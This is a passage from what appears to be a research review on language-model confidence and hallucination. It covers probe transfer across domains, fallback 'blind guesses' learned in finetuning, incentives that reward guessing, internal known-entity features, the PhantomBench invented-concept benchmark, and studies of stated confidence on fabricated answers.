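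Probes trained on mathematics transfer poorly to factual questions and code. Li and colleagues trained such probes on Qwen2.5 models as a baseline for CoCA, their method for training models to state their confidence.

| Model | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, code | AUROC, facts | ECE, mathematics | ECE, code | ECE, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
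| 3B | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 7B | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The two larger models lost most of their ranking ability out of domain, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose for every model. A separate language model trained to predict the 7B model's success did no better. Its AUROC fell from 0.83 in mathematics to 0.55 on code and 0.61 on facts.

The accuracy figures also show the direction of the largest calibration errors, which, as with P(IK), can be either overconfidence or underconfidence. The 7B model got 77% of the coding problems right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.23 of its ECE of 0.71. At least 0.48 must be underconfidence. The 1.5B model got only 20% of the factual questions right, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.20 of its ECE of 0.46, and most of the error is overconfidence.

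Transfer also varies between language models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests probes by moving them between three datasets. Probes on Llama kept 81% of their accuracy margin over always guessing the more common outcome, while probes on Gemma and Qwen did worse, on average, than that baseline. Within programming, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports strong transfer from a harder benchmark to an easier one, especially when the prompts had a similar structure.

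### The best case for probes and the best case against them

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled the entities in long answers as supported or unsupported. From these labels, the probes learned to estimate the probability that each token belongs to an unsupported entity.

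On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on general factual prompts and the same on medical prompts from a dataset not used in training. It also separated right from wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.86, though it had not been trained on mathematical errors. Semantic entropy scored 0.71, 0.60 and 0.79 on the same three tests. Probes with finetuned adapters did slightly better than the linear probe, but on long answers they caught only about 70% of unsupported entities at a threshold where they wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. A human annotator agreed with only 84% of the labels in a sample of 50.

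Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, present the strongest evidence against transfer. They trained over 2,000 probes and moved the training data progressively further from the test questions, keeping the number of examples fixed. They measured how much answer quality improves when the least confident answers are rejected, on a scale where 0 matches a random ranking and 1 a perfect one. The table gives short-answer results for SAPLMA using middle-layer states averaged over the answer, a simple design that they found to be among the most robust.

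| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| None (probability of the whole answer) | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Out of domain, the plain probability of the answer did better than the probe in every case. Of the 11 trained methods compared on short answers, only one ever beat it out of domain, by 0.02, and that method also uses the answer's probability. On long answers, both the probes and the answer's probability were close to chance out of domain. The losses were smaller when a language model, rather than an automatic consistency score, was used to grade the answers.

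The hidden states still contained information about correctness after the shift, since new probes trained on each dataset worked well, but the relation between hidden states and correctness had changed. Some design choices made little difference in domain but a large one elsewhere. For example, when the training data came from a different task, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.25, while one on the last layer scored −0.05.

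These results seem to conflict partly because the studies use different baselines. Token probabilities are a weak signal on the long texts that Obeso and colleagues focus on, but a strong one on short answers. In their test of Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the entropy of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not compare against answer probabilities, which are available only after the model answers.

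The training data differ as well. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 responses on many subjects, and in their medical test the probe still had to find invented entities in long text. Stacey and colleagues used 1,800 examples, though they found similar results with two or four times as many. In their table, a mixture of datasets also transferred better than any single dataset with the same number of examples.

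Training probes on varied data does not make them reliable, however. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven pooled question-answering datasets and applied them to individual claims in long texts about subjects such as books, cities and inventions. The best probes performed about as well as the best training-free methods, including semantic entropy with five samples, and needed only one answer. But the best method varied between models and subjects, and some probes were close to chance in some subjects. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

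One compromise is to rely less on the probe as questions differ more from its training data. Stacey and colleagues did this by combining SAPLMA with the answer's probability. On short answers from Llama, the combination scored 0.66 in domain and between 0.57 and 0.61 elsewhere. Under the larger shifts, it scored the same as the answer's probability alone, so the probe added nothing.

### What a transferable direction measures

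A direction that transfers may not track whether answers are correct. A model usually judges its own answers correctly, so a probe trained on correctness might learn to detect the model's judgement instead. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates the two by examining answers the model misjudges, such as wrong answers that it confidently endorses.

In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, the direction for self-judgement transferred both ways between mathematics and factual recall, but the direction for correctness had an estimated performance below chance in every case. Ordinary correctness probes often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected.

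This limits how well a probe trained on one dataset can detect errors the model believes in another. Tan and colleagues' predictors could still detect many self-consistent errors after training on a different dataset. However, both datasets were factual, and a model may repeat an answer every time without endorsing it when asked.

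## What a model falls back on when it lacks the answer

A model that lacks an answer might guess, respond "I don't know," or repeat something it has already written. Kang and colleagues propose that finetuning largely determines which of these it does. Some finetuning questions cover material the base model learned in pretraining, so it already has useful associations between question and answer. For questions on material it never learned, fitting each answer individually is hard, but the model can still lower its loss by learning what the answers tend to look like.

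Let $U$ be the set of unfamiliar finetuning examples, $s_i$ the target answer or reward function for example $i$, and $\ell(q,s_i)$ the loss on that example when the model's responses follow the distribution $q$. The best single distribution for all of these examples is

$$q^{*}=\arg\min_{q}\ \sum_{i\in U}\ell(q,s_i).$$

Because $q^{*}$ does not depend on the question, a model that follows it responds to every question the same way. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". They hypothesize that models learn the blind guess during finetuning and drift towards it as test questions become less familiar.

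### Tests on Llama 2

Researchers finetuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU and TriviaQA and tested it on questions from the same datasets, so that the format stayed familiar and only the required knowledge varied. They counted an MMLU question as more unfamiliar the less probability the base model gave to the correct letter. They finetuned one model on MMLU data in which the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D. In the second model's data, only the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, and the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

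Kang and colleagues' result has a direct implication for calibration, which they did not measure. Suppose both models give only their blind guess on questions whose answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Both will be right 25% of the time. The first model's confidence is 0.25, which is perfectly calibrated, and the second's is 0.5, which is overconfident by 0.25. The labels on unfamiliar finetuning examples can therefore make two models with the same gaps in their knowledge differ in calibration.

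On TriviaQA, there were three versions of the finetuning data:

- the true answer to every question;
- the true answer to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones;
- the same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random.

As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second answered "I don't know" more often. The third model, a control, answered "I don't know" at the same rate regardless of familiarity. Frequent exposure to the phrase is therefore not enough to make a model abstain on unfamiliar questions; the phrase has to be attached to questions the base model can't answer.

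Kang and colleagues also trained Llama 2 as a confidence predictor, to predict whether a given answer was correct. Half of the answers to familiar training questions were correct, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were all correct in one version of the training data and all wrong in another. On unfamiliar test questions, the predictions drifted towards 1 (correct) with the first version and towards 0 (wrong) with the second, whether or not the answer was right.

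This may help explain why trained predictors are overconfident in some new fields and underconfident in others. If a predictor learns from the model's own answers, most of its unfamiliar examples are wrong, so it should fall back on low confidence. If it learns from a more knowledgeable model's answers, many of its examples are correct claims that it cannot check, so it may learn to rate such claims as likely to be true. Kang and colleagues found this difference when they trained Llama 2 to summarize the plots of books and films, using predictors as the reward. In the summaries, 80% of the facts were true with a predictor trained on Llama 2's own answers, compared with 54% with one trained on GPT-3.5's.

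All of these models were finetuned for one narrow task. An assistant is finetuned on thousands of tasks, so it probably learns a different fallback for each type of question, such as a plausible date when someone asks for a birthday. Kang and colleagues also note that many real questions are partly familiar, and their hypothesis is less informative about those.

### What pretraining changes

Networks without pretraining behave similarly. *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), which Kang and colleagues cite, found that their predictions tend towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the best constant prediction is the share of each class in the training data. A digit classifier trained on equal numbers of each digit would approach 10% for each one, so its confidence would fall, as it should. But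 predictions often remain far from that constant. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, for example, was still highly confident on random noise.

Pretraining changes which examples determine the constant output a model falls back on. A network trained from scratch has only its training set, so its fallback reflects the whole set. A pretrained model can fit the familiar finetuning examples with what it already knows, so the unfamiliar ones determine its fallback. Developers can therefore relabel the unfamiliar examples to change what the model does when it lacks an answer, while it still answers familiar questions.

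Models also have fallbacks before any finetuning. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models lists to complete with more spaces than correct answers, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. Small models mostly repeated themselves. In the Pythia family, where all models had the same training data, larger models gave more correct answers and repeated themselves less, but they also made up more false answers. The same change occurred as pretraining progressed, and instruction tuning generally pushed models further in that direction.

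Ivgi and colleagues had Pythia models complete numbered lists about invented subjects. About 15% of the answers from models with under a billion parameters were fabrications, compared with over 30% for larger models. Most of the other answers were repetitions, and no model abstained. The numbered format encourages a model to keep going, but models still fabricated answers even when the prompt included examples of abstaining. Readers can spot repetition more easily than fabrication, so missing knowledge becomes harder to notice as models improve.

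### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues compared two reward functions. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but one gave −3 for abstaining and the other gave 0. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

$$2p-3(1-p)=5p-3.$$

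When abstaining scores −3, guessing is better if its probability of being correct, $p$, is above zero. When abstaining scores 0, abstaining is better if $p$ is below 0.6. A blind guess among four options has $p=0.25$ and an expected reward of −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the model trained with a score of −3 for abstaining guessed more, and the model trained with a score of 0 abstained more.

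The first reward function resembles ordinary grading, in which "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. They argue that models still guess after post-training because developers optimize them for such benchmarks.

Their proposed remedy is to put a penalty in the instructions for each question. The model is told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, because a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering is then

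$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3. In Kang and colleagues' second reward function, a mistake costs 1.5 times what a correct answer earns, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.6.

#### Replies to the incentive argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that false answers come from the structure of language models, so better incentives cannot remove them. Kalai and colleagues had already pointed out that a system can avoid false answers entirely by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and outputting "I don't know" to all others, but such a system would be far less useful than a general assistant.

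A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right and acts on that estimate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The prompt stated the threshold and the score for abstaining. At a threshold of 0.75, every model scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

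The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", this rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold.

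The models couldn't estimate their chances of being correct, but they also barely followed the threshold when they didn't have to estimate. In a separate test, Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

These models are small, and larger ones do respond to stated penalties. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the penalty for a mistake rose, but they still scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

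Moon's results are also compatible with the claim that incentives during training matter, because Moon changed the instructions given to finished models, not how developers train and select them. Kang and colleagues' experiments show that changing the reward in training changes the fallback. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the size of the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. But a reward that makes a model abstain more often may not make it abstain on the right questions.

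### Known and unknown names

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

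They then used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction ideally corresponds to one recognizable property, called a feature. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown names, across all four entity types. For example, the feature for unknown names responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". It was also more active on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

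To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to the hidden state $x$ at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d.$$

Researchers asked the 2-billion-parameter assistant 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made it refuse almost every time. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals and led the assistant to make up facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

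The directions affected the assistant even though the autoencoders had been trained on the base model. This suggests that post-training teaches a model to refuse partly by using a representation of familiarity that it acquired in pretraining. The directions can cause or prevent refusals, but it is unclear how much they contribute in normal use, because the added vectors were about twice the size of the hidden state.

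*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with refusal as the default. A user's question activates features that promote an "I can't answer" response, and features for known entities suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known entities, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

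#### A familiar name without the fact

A model can recognize a person's name without knowing the particular fact it is asked for. If recognizing the name turns off the refusal in such a case, the model has to guess. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image classification that he did not write. Their explanation is that the name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall a paper.

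This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors based on learned associations mostly concern famous people. It also means confidence may be least reliable when a model is familiar with the subject but not with the detail in question. For example, a model could answer an obscure question about a celebrity more confidently than an equally obscure question about a little-known person.

The model may still have other internal signs that it is about to make a mistake. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma assistant whose activation before the answer began separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature also responds to ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information. But these signs do not reliably affect what the model says. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown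 entities.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, but the answer token still scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

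Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer or abstain to a small share of each model's components (median 5.2%). Components that promote answering act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. However, two of the three datasets consist of questions whose answers are missing from a supplied text, and models may handle those differently from questions about facts they never learned.

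### How often models guess

A simple measure of this behaviour is the guessing rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. With $W$ wrong answers and $A$ abstentions, the guessing rate is $W/(W+A)$.

Kalai and colleagues tested their four models, which were at the frontier in late 2025, on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They report accuracy and the average score when each wrong answer loses one point. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share of wrong answers, and from that the guessing rate. Because the published scores are rounded, each rate could be off by a few percentage points.

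| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

The most accurate model also had the highest guessing rate, and the least accurate had the lowest. Developers who choose models by accuracy alone have no reason to prefer one that abstains.

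A model's guessing rate can change a lot without any change in what it knows. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% and the guessing rate from 86% to about 24%. Accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so an ordinary leaderboard would have ranked the more cautious system lower.

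Users may not welcome that caution either. InfoQ (2025) reports that OpenAI reduced the error rate on SimpleQA from 75% in o4-mini to 26% in GPT-5-thinking-mini, and quotes a commenter's objection that over half of the newer model's replies would be "I don't know". Live Science published a similar objection about user experience. These objections might deter developers from adopting the remedy, but they don't count against the explanation of why models guess. SimpleQA questions are deliberately hard, so the same model would presumably abstain less on everyday questions.

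The guessing rate doesn't measure calibration, because it depends on when the model answers as well as on how confident it is. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 100 questions, with a confidence of 0.6 on half of them and 0.1 on the other half. The table shows what happens if it answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Guessing rate |
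|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 65 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The model's confidence and calibration are the same in every row, but the guessing rate ranges from 100% to 0%. The last row also shows that a model can get a perfect guessing rate of 0% by refusing every question, including the 35 it would have got right.

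## Invented entities and false premises

When a model answers an obscure question correctly, it may have learned the answer in training or guessed it. A question about an invented person, place or event removes that ambiguity, because any specific answer is wrong. Experimenters therefore need no answer key, and the right confidence in any specific answer is 0.

Two other kinds of question also lack a straightforward answer, but they test different abilities.

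| Kind of question | Example | What the model has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | What is the capital city of Eprurg? | It has never learned of such a country |
| False claim about real things | Name a reason why human blood is colorless | Blood is red |
| Unknown answer | Who was the first person to use fire? | Nobody knows |

Only the question about Eprurg requires knowledge that the model lacks. A model that explains why blood is colorless has almost certainly learned that blood is red but fails to use that knowledge. Questions with unknown answers can be easy, because books and web pages often include the fact that nobody knows the answer.

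Invented entities also make confidence harder to score. Every specific answer is wrong, so overconfidence is the mean confidence in those answers, and AUROC can't be calculated without a control group of real questions. But the reply "There is no such country" is correct and deserves high confidence. Averaging confidence over all replies would therefore penalize a model for high confidence that the premise is false.

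### PhantomBench

The largest test of this kind is *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026). Jung and Gonen invented technical terms by replacing half the words in a real term with words from other terms or with blends of two words. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They invented events, places and creative works by attaching a distinctive phrase to a common pattern, as in the invented conference "Methods in Intelligent Human".

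They then searched for each name in Dolma, an open corpus of 3.4 billion documents, using four styles of capitalization. They rejected any name with even one match, which removed 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates. After thinning out names that reused the same pattern, they had 62,411 invented concepts: 36,901 terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 entities such as festivals, elections and accidents.

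The study tested 23 models, six of them on the full benchmark. Some prompts asked whether a concept exists, while others assumed it does and asked what it means, or when or where it happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply abstained, which could mean expressing uncertainty, challenging the question or asking for context. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that did not abstain. The table gives the rates (%) for the six core models, with each of the 17 concept categories weighted equally.

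| Model | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| Average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 |

On average, the models were twice as likely to explain an invented concept as to confirm that it exists. Gemma 3 raises both averages, but the ratio is about the same without it (22.8% for explaining and 10.2% for confirming). Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more when the question presupposes that the concept exists. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B supplied dates and places less often than it confirmed existence. The kind of answer also matters, because a date has to be specific, whereas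 a model can often work out a plausible meaning from the parts of a term. For example, the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" sounds like a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole.

#### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger and newer models were not consistently better. The next table gives hallucination rates (%) on a subset of 1,200 invented entities.

| Model | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
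|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 13.6 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.2 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 34.2 |
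| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

Within the Qwen 3 family, fabrication rates generally fell up to 14 billion parameters and then rose sharply at 32 billion. The open reasoning models usually recognized that an entity didn't exist when asked directly, but they fabricated far more than most other models when asked anything else about it. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort to medium lowered its fabrication rate on places from 80.4% to 67.5%. But only about half of those longer replies finished within the token limit, and Jung and Gonen excluded the rest, so the drop may be due to that exclusion rather than to the extra reasoning.

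Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B had an average hallucination rate of 47%, against 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral 7B had a higher rate than the Mistral model it was built on (76% against 67%), and so did SaulLM 7B on legal terms (90% against 64%). The higher rates may be due to the invented terms resembling vocabulary from the specialist training, although the MedGemma result shows that such training doesn't always increase fabrication.

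#### Do invented concepts stand in for rare ones?

Tests with invented concepts are more informative if models treat those concepts like real ones they barely know. Jung and Gonen compared abstention on invented concepts with abstention on rare ones (at most 15 matches in Dolma) and common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with abstention on rare concepts and 0.31 with abstention on common ones. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for instance by admitting a lack of knowledge.

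This suggests that models respond to unfamiliarity and can't tell directly that something doesn't exist. PhantomBench is therefore a reasonable guide to which models and question types will cause trouble with rare concepts. The two rates could still be far apart, even if they rise and fall together. Abstaining is also the wrong response when the model knows the rare concept. The models that abstained most on invented concepts tended to abstain more on common ones too, so part of their good performance may come from general caution.

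Models also fabricated somewhat more about names to which a language model assigned high probability and names that closely resembled a real one. The correlations were only about 0.2, but they had the same sign in all seven open models tested. Classifiers similarly give higher confidence to unfamiliar inputs that look like their training data.

#### Limits of the check, and web search

A name missing from Dolma may still refer to something real. When Gemini 2.5 Flash searched the web for 2,260 of the concepts, it flagged 4.6% as real, and Dolma contained a variant of the name for 6.9%. Excluding either group changed every rate by less than its margin of error. A more awkward problem is that an invented name can resemble a real one. One of Jung and Gonen's examples, "Battle for Wagner", resembles the Battle of Fort Wagner in the American Civil War, so a model that answers "1863" may have confused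 the two names instead of making up a date.

The hallucination rate can also miss errors. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false information in 17% of them. Qwen 3 8B, for example, correctly doubted the "Delta Air train crash" but then described another incident that Jung and Gonen marked as fabricated.

They also noticed that web search often helps commercial assistants abstain, probably because a search for an invented name finds nothing. Search helps less when a rare concept has a few poor matches or the language has little online text. Some hospitals and government bodies can't allow web search for privacy or security reasons.

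### Is stated confidence higher on fabrications?

An early study that measured stated confidence as well as abstention is *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Its benchmark, UnknownBench, combines three sets of questions, each with an answerable control group:

- 2,078 questions about invented animals, foods, medicines, countries and other things, including Eprurg;
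- 2,365 questions with false premises from FalseQA, an existing dataset that includes the question about colorless blood;
- 2,173 real search queries in which an invented word replaces a noun, such as "What is the orange stuff on my Wazzasoft?"

GPT-4 did best, refusing 65% of the unanswerable questions and 12% of the answerable ones. The base version of Llama 2 13B refused about 7% of both kinds, while its chat version refused 31% of the unanswerable questions and 13% of the answerable ones. These models are now very old, but the design of the confidence test is still useful for comparison. Liu, Wang and colleagues showed each model a question, told it not to answer, and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Most models gave higher ratings to answerable questions than to unanswerable ones.

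In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked models from the OLMo 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families how confident they were in answers they had already given. The models were moderately confident in correct answers and most confident in plausible fabrications, such as details of a syndrome with a made-up name. The AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, so a user who trusted the more confident answers would do worse than chance (0.5).

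This result would be important if it held generally, but Mason and Anand do not report the confidence scale, the number of questions or the correctness labels behind these AUROCs. Without the labels, readers cannot tell how they scored a model that confidently and correctly said that the syndrome does not exist.

The choice of questions could also produce an inversion. Some of the true facts sound false, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings, while the fabrications that received the highest confidence were chosen to sound plausible. If a model's confidence depends only on how plausible a claim sounds, comparing strange truths with plausible falsehoods will push AUROC below 0.5. The same model could score above 0.5 on ordinary questions, where plausible answers are more often true.

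#### The impossibility argument

Mason and Anand argue that the inversion has a structural cause, and they prove a related theorem. Suppose someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should give the conclusion with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ if the study exists, and abstain with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ if it doesn't. A model that receives only the question has to behave the same way in both cases, so the two probabilities would have to add up to at least $2(1-\epsilon)$. That is more than 1 whenever $\epsilon<0.5$, so no such model can meet both requirements.

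The proof is valid, but it does not imply that stated confidence must be inverted or even uninformative. A model's training data come from one world and contain evidence about which researchers exist in it. A model that can't tell whether the study exists could also state low confidence, and its stated confidence could be calibrated over many such questions.

Mason and Anand also argue informally that no training signal would teach a model that outputs only text to pair accurate confidence with accurate answers. But the calibration rewards in RLCR, CoCA and CALIBER are such signals, and they improved stated confidence, though imperfectly on unfamiliar questions.

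#### An audit of an on-device model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tests the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple offers to app developers. The model gave a substantive answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, each time with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and abstained on the rest. On the same questions, the rate was 26.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 12.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.3% for Ministral 3B. The Apple model refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable control questions. The grader identified abstentions using a fixed list of phrases, so it may have missed some corrections worded in other ways.

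The Apple model's AUROC of 0.47 comes from ordinary factual questions, not the false-premise set, and reflects nearly constant confidence, which averaged 98.8 out of 100. The audit therefore does not show an inversion. The other three models' stated confidence was about equally useless for ranking answers, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, but they confidently fabricated answers much less often. A model can therefore be good at rejecting false premises even if its stated confidence is uninformative.

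The three studies differ in what they compared and when they asked for confidence:

| Study | Comparison | Confidence requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Answerable and unanswerable questions | Before any answer | Usually higher on answerable questions |
| Mason and Anand | Correct answers and fabrications | After the answer | Higher on fabrications (AUROC 0.28 to 0.36) |
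| Pandey and colleagues | Right and wrong answers to factual questions | With the answer | Nearly constant (AUROC 0.47) |

Differences in the prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Liu, Wang and colleagues directed models' attention to the premise by telling them to give a low rating if a question seemed unanswerable, whereas Mason and Anand directed it away from the premise by asking about an answer the model had already given.

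Other studies of small models support near-constant confidence more than inversion. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. The worst cases combined low accuracy with spread-out token probabilities, a sign of doubt that the models' stated confidence did not reflect. On present evidence, the inversion has been found on one set of questions, in small open models, while near-maximum stated confidence is a common problem.

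### Confidence in an answer despite doubt about the premise

A model can doubt that something exists and still be very confident in an answer about it. Take the question "Which airline was involved in the Delta Air train crash?" The crash is one of PhantomBench's inventions. If $E$ means that the crash happened and $a$ is the answer "Delta", then

$$P(a\text{ is correct})=P(E)\times P(a\text{ is correct}\mid E).$$

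Suppose the model internally estimates a 10% chance that the crash happened, and a 95% chance that the airline was Delta if it did. The right confidence in "Delta" is therefore 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. A model that states 0.95 has given the probability of the answer assuming that the premise is true.

Training text can explain this mistake. Most text that asks which airline was involved in a crash is about a real crash, and an airline's name usually follows. The next-token probabilities can therefore strongly favour "Delta" even if the model would express doubt when asked whether the crash happened. The results for gpt-oss-20b at low effort fit this explanation. It treated only 4.7% of invented entities as real when asked whether they exist, but gave a location without sufficient doubt for 80.4% of them. As with the known-entity features described earlier, a model can still answer despite internal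 evidence that a name is unfamiliar.

Asking a model for its confidence after it has answered may not recover its earlier doubt. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 3B's confidence fell when experimenters replaced its own wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer. They conclude that the part of the model that produces stated confidence responds to the answer the model has committed to and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is correct.

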